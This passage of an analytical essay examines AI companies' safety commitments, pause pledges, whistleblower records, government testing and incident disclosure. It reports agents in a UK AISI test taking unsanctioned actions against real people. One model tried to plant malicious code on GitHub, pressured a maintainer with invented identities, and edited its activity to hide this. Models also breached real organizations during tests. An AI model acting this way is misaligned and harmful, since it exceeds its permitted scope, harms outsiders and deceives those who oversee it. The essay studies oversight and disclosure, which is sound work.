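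The audit also depends more on disclosure than its subject suggests. Wang and colleagues used only information that the companies had released, and left out leaks and press reports. A zero means that they found no adequate public evidence, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could therefore score badly because it kept its commitments without publishing evidence that it had.

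Scores can also be too high, because the scorers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Other points took no effort to earn. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but that commitment covers only audio and images, and half of the companies made no models that produce either.

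Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16, including IBM and Meta, had published nothing that earned any of the three points. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each, and no company earned all three. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because even if all five companies that scored had earned two points, the average would be 21%.

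A company may have a good reason not to disclose its security measures, since a full description would help attackers. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure is evidently compatible with security. Protecting model weights mattered less for Meta, which released its main models openly in the period the audit covers.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership itself raised their scores slightly, since it was the main way to earn a point for joining a forum that shares information on risks. The commitments also suit developers of frontier models better than companies such as Salesforce or Palantir, which is one of the paper's criticisms. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities,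 which they had commercial reasons to do anyway.

### Promises to pause

Outsiders can track a promise to stop building a model more easily than a promise to empower a team, because they can compare successive versions of the document that contains it. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified dangers.

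In the best-known change, Anthropic replaced its commitment to a unilateral pause with a commitment only to consider one, depending on what competitors do. The change came in version 3.0 of its framework, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pauses in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated as well.

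The usual argument for pledging to pause only if rivals do is that if one careful company stops alone, a less careful one will build the dangerous model anyway. That is a serious argument, but the condition defeats the purpose of the pledge. If four companies each promise to pause only if the other three do, they all keep their word even if none of them pauses. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

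In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The proposals depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopping at once on identical and verifiable terms. They do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. These statements are soft disclosure by the tests that distinguish it from hard disclosure, and they are softer than the companies' earlier pledges.

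CSET's idea of tying hands assumes that a company is harmed by breaking its commitments. The harm here seems to have been small. A panel that knew about the change and criticized it still gave Anthropic's safety framework the highest grade, a B−. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* brought the criticism to a wider audience but did not check the panel's findings independently. If retreating does a company so little harm, the original pledges were weaker signals than they appeared.

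However, only a company that has made a pledge can weaken it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have published no safety framework, so they had none to weaken. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. Whether or not that is right, not having broken a pause pledge isn't evidence in Mistral's favor.

Some smaller promises are easier to check. Two companies have promised to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives its chatbot. Anthropic has kept its promise. It has published its prompts since August 2024 and said it would log changes, and by June 2026 its log covered 13 models. But the disclosure is less complete than it looks. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that the published prompts omit the descriptions of the tools available to the model, and the Future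 of Life Institute says they still do.

xAI began publishing its prompts only after trouble. Unauthorized changes to Grok's prompt caused political censorship in February 2025 and racially charged answers that May. xAI responded by releasing the prompts and promising regular updates, but the latest update that the Future of Life Institute recorded, in evidence running to June 2026, dates from December 2025. The timing fits legitimacy theory well. The content doesn't, because a published prompt is a hard disclosure that users can compare with the chatbot's behavior.

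### Whistleblowing policies against the record

A whistleblowing policy is a promise to employees, and court cases and press reports give outsiders some idea of whether a company keeps it. The Future of Life Institute rated each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items and separately listed known disputes.

| Company | Policy score | Is the policy public? | Disputes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
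| Anthropic | 5.7 | Yes | No reported retaliation since mid-2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | In part | Several employees' claims of retaliation, which Google disputes or has not answered |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Yes | Disputed firing of an executive in January 2026 |
| Meta | 4.7 | In part | Legal action to silence a former director |
| xAI | 1.0 | No | Leak by staff worried about the use of their recorded faces |
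| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | In part | Firing in 2021 of an employee who had reported a sexual assault |
| Mistral | 0.5 | No | None reported |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | No | None reported |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | No | None reported |

Companies with better policies do not have cleaner records. Three of the four companies with the best policies have recent disputes, and the three with no reported disputes have almost no written policy. The reviewers found the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba inconsistent with their policies. Only Anthropic does well on both policy and record.

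An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, at a cost of $50,000 per breach. Meta sought the order under an agreement she signed when she left. The ratings include an item on whether a company's policy says that such agreements cannot prevent people from reporting safety concerns. Meta scored zero on this item, while Anthropic and Google scored nine and OpenAI seven. Meta's written policy was a fair guide to its conduct on this point, though this is not apparent from its average score of 4.7.

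Much of the record consists of allegations. A Google engineer says the company dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, but Google denies his claim. A British judge rejected another employee's claim that Google had punished her for whistleblowing. OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, but gave an unrelated reason. Few of the disputes concern the dangers of AI models. Google and Meta employ far more people than Anthropic, so they would have more disputes even if all three companies treated their employees equally well.

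One weakness of the policy scores is that an item scores zero if the company has disclosed nothing about it. Even so, they show gaps among the top-scoring companies. Anthropic has full marks for provisions specific to AI safety but only 3 out of 10 for how it investigates reports. It does not promise to acknowledge a report within seven days or to give feedback within three months, while OpenAI promises both. No company has committed to watch for retaliation after an investigation ends.

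### What government tests show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models from several developers, so its results do not depend on the developers' own disclosures. However, it needs access to the models, which the major developers grant through voluntary agreements.

The institute's best-known comparison was unplanned. In July 2026, it was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. An agent (a model working through many steps on its own) had to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes how some agents instead took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet.

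| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

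If the two models were equally prone to such behavior and every run were independent, there would be less than a 2% chance of Sol having at most one of the ten bad runs. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single line of activity. The ratio of 17 to 2 therefore overstates the difference between the models.

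Later experiments still suggest a difference between the models. Anthropic replayed the worst run from a point shortly before the attack, and Mythos 5 went ahead in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Each replay began from a transcript that had already gone wrong, so the 83% does not estimate how often the model would do this from a fresh start.

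In the institute's own simulations, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its written reasoning frequently treated the targets as part of the simulation, on invalid grounds. The rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers edited the summary given to the model to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). Järviniemi and colleagues had similar results with other developers' models, but the problem was most marked in Mythos 5.

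Among the companies in FLI's index that also have a transparency score, Anthropic discloses the most. It also leads every expert rating, yet its model behaved worst in the test. Taken at face value, this result fits poorly with signaling theory, but a test with the safeguards off is weak evidence about a company's practice. AISI gave the agents open internet access and had the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking, switched off. A developer's practice includes those filters, its monitoring and its choice of customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the disabled filters are the ones the company uses on its general-release models.

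The tester was also partly at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear whether models with safety training needed that instruction. The results also depend on ability, since a weaker model may be unable to sustain a set of false identities. Such a table omits companies that refuse access.

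The result is still some evidence about Anthropic, because switching off the filters leaves a model's training in place, and training is part of a developer's practice. Some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Developers also run their own models without these filters, so the test conditions resemble those inside the companies.

### Who made incidents public, and how soon

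Several of those internal tests went wrong in 2026, and whether the company or an outsider disclosed each accident first is a demanding test of signaling theory. A company with something to hide can publish good results, but it gains little from announcing an accident that nobody has noticed. Confirming an accident that others have already reported is much less damaging, and legitimacy theory predicts that any company under scrutiny will do it.

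The table gives dates for four incidents. The dates for the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, come partly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public first | Time since the event | Time since the responsible body found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, July 16 | 3 days | OpenAI confirmed its role on July 21, after 1 day |
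| Claude models breach three organizations | From April | Anthropic, July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaches another system | January | Anthropic, September 9 | 7 to 8 months | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act outside AISI's test | July 25–28 | AISI, August 4 | 7 days | 7 days |

OpenAI's case is mixed. Hugging Face, the victim, had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. But OpenAI itself linked the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so the next day. That was quick, although a company that expected investigators to trace the attack would also have had good reason to be quick.

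Anthropic's disclosure in July was closer to voluntary. Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company found the breaches on July 24 and told the organizations on July 27. Two of the three had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026), so the admission could have been expensive. It was also hard disclosure, because Anthropic gave the number of test runs it had searched, the models involved and the methods they had used to break in.

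Two facts weaken the signal. First, Anthropic started its search only after OpenAI's July 21 announcement, when every developer could expect questions about its own tests. Both theories predict more disclosure after a scandal, so the timing doesn't favor either theory. Second, Anthropic told the victims three days before it announced the breaches. Any of them could then have gone public, so Anthropic gave up less by announcing the breaches than it would have before telling them. If law or contract required it to tell the victims, even less of the disclosure was voluntary.

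The long delays in the table reflect slow detection more than reluctance to disclose. In the main July case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The earliest of the July breaches had gone unnoticed since April, and the January breach was unknown for at least six months. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged behavior like that in the AISI incident. The breaches it missed in its own tests earlier in the year are a reason to doubt this, even if it has improved its monitoring since.

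The timing is harder to establish for Google and Meta. The Indian Express lists them and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed misbehavior by their agents, and Kumari mentions an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark model. Neither source gives dates or reports who first disclosed the incidents.

Harm to ordinary users usually becomes public through people outside the company. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths in which they say chatbots encouraged self-harm, and the Future of Life Institute draws its account of these cases from lawsuits and news reports. Bereaved families have strong reasons to speak, whereas being sued discourages a company from doing so. A company that volunteers accidents in its own tests therefore won't necessarily disclose harm from its products.

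### Why careful companies can look worse

An incident enters the record only if it happens, someone detects it and someone publishes it. Companies differ on all three, and a company that searches hard and publishes what it finds can easily look worse than one that does neither. The figures below are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 4 | 12 |
| Share the company detects | 75% | 25% |
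| Incidents detected | 3 | 3 |
| Share of those it publishes | All | One in three |
| Incidents on the public record | 3 | 1 |

Company B had three times as many accidents as Company A, but only a third as many appear in the public record. A customer who relied on that record would choose the company with more accidents, and Company A would learn that searching for accidents loses customers.

Anthropic's search shows how much the number of recorded incidents depends on how thoroughly a company looks. The July breaches took place in six of 141,006 test runs. If the company had checked a random 10,000 of those runs, it would have had about a 64% chance of missing all six, and could then honestly have reported finding nothing.

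Even the full search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found them in August while assembling records for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and so discovered the January breach. Preparing for the outside review therefore added an incident to Anthropic's record before METR had reported any findings.

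The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Claude is from the same family as the models under investigation and may share their blind spots, so its review is good but not conclusive evidence that the list is complete.

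Other developers may not have looked as hard. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a group that studies AI hacking, told Reuters in July that he suspected a range of top companies had had incidents they either didn't detect or didn't disclose. His work inclines him to expect such incidents, but the later disclosures lend his suspicion some support. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, the three companies that FLI's panel gave failing grades, are not on The Indian Express's list of companies that have disclosed incidents. They may have had none, run fewer tests of this kind, or never searched for incidents.

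Dividing incidents by the number of runs searched would remove part of the distortion, but only when the tests are similar. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and Anthropic found breaches in 6 of 141,006, which makes AISI's rate about 1,900 times as high. AISI deliberately connected every agent to the internet and counted failed attempts. Anthropic searched runs in which Claude might have had access by mistake, and counted only those in which it broke into a real system.
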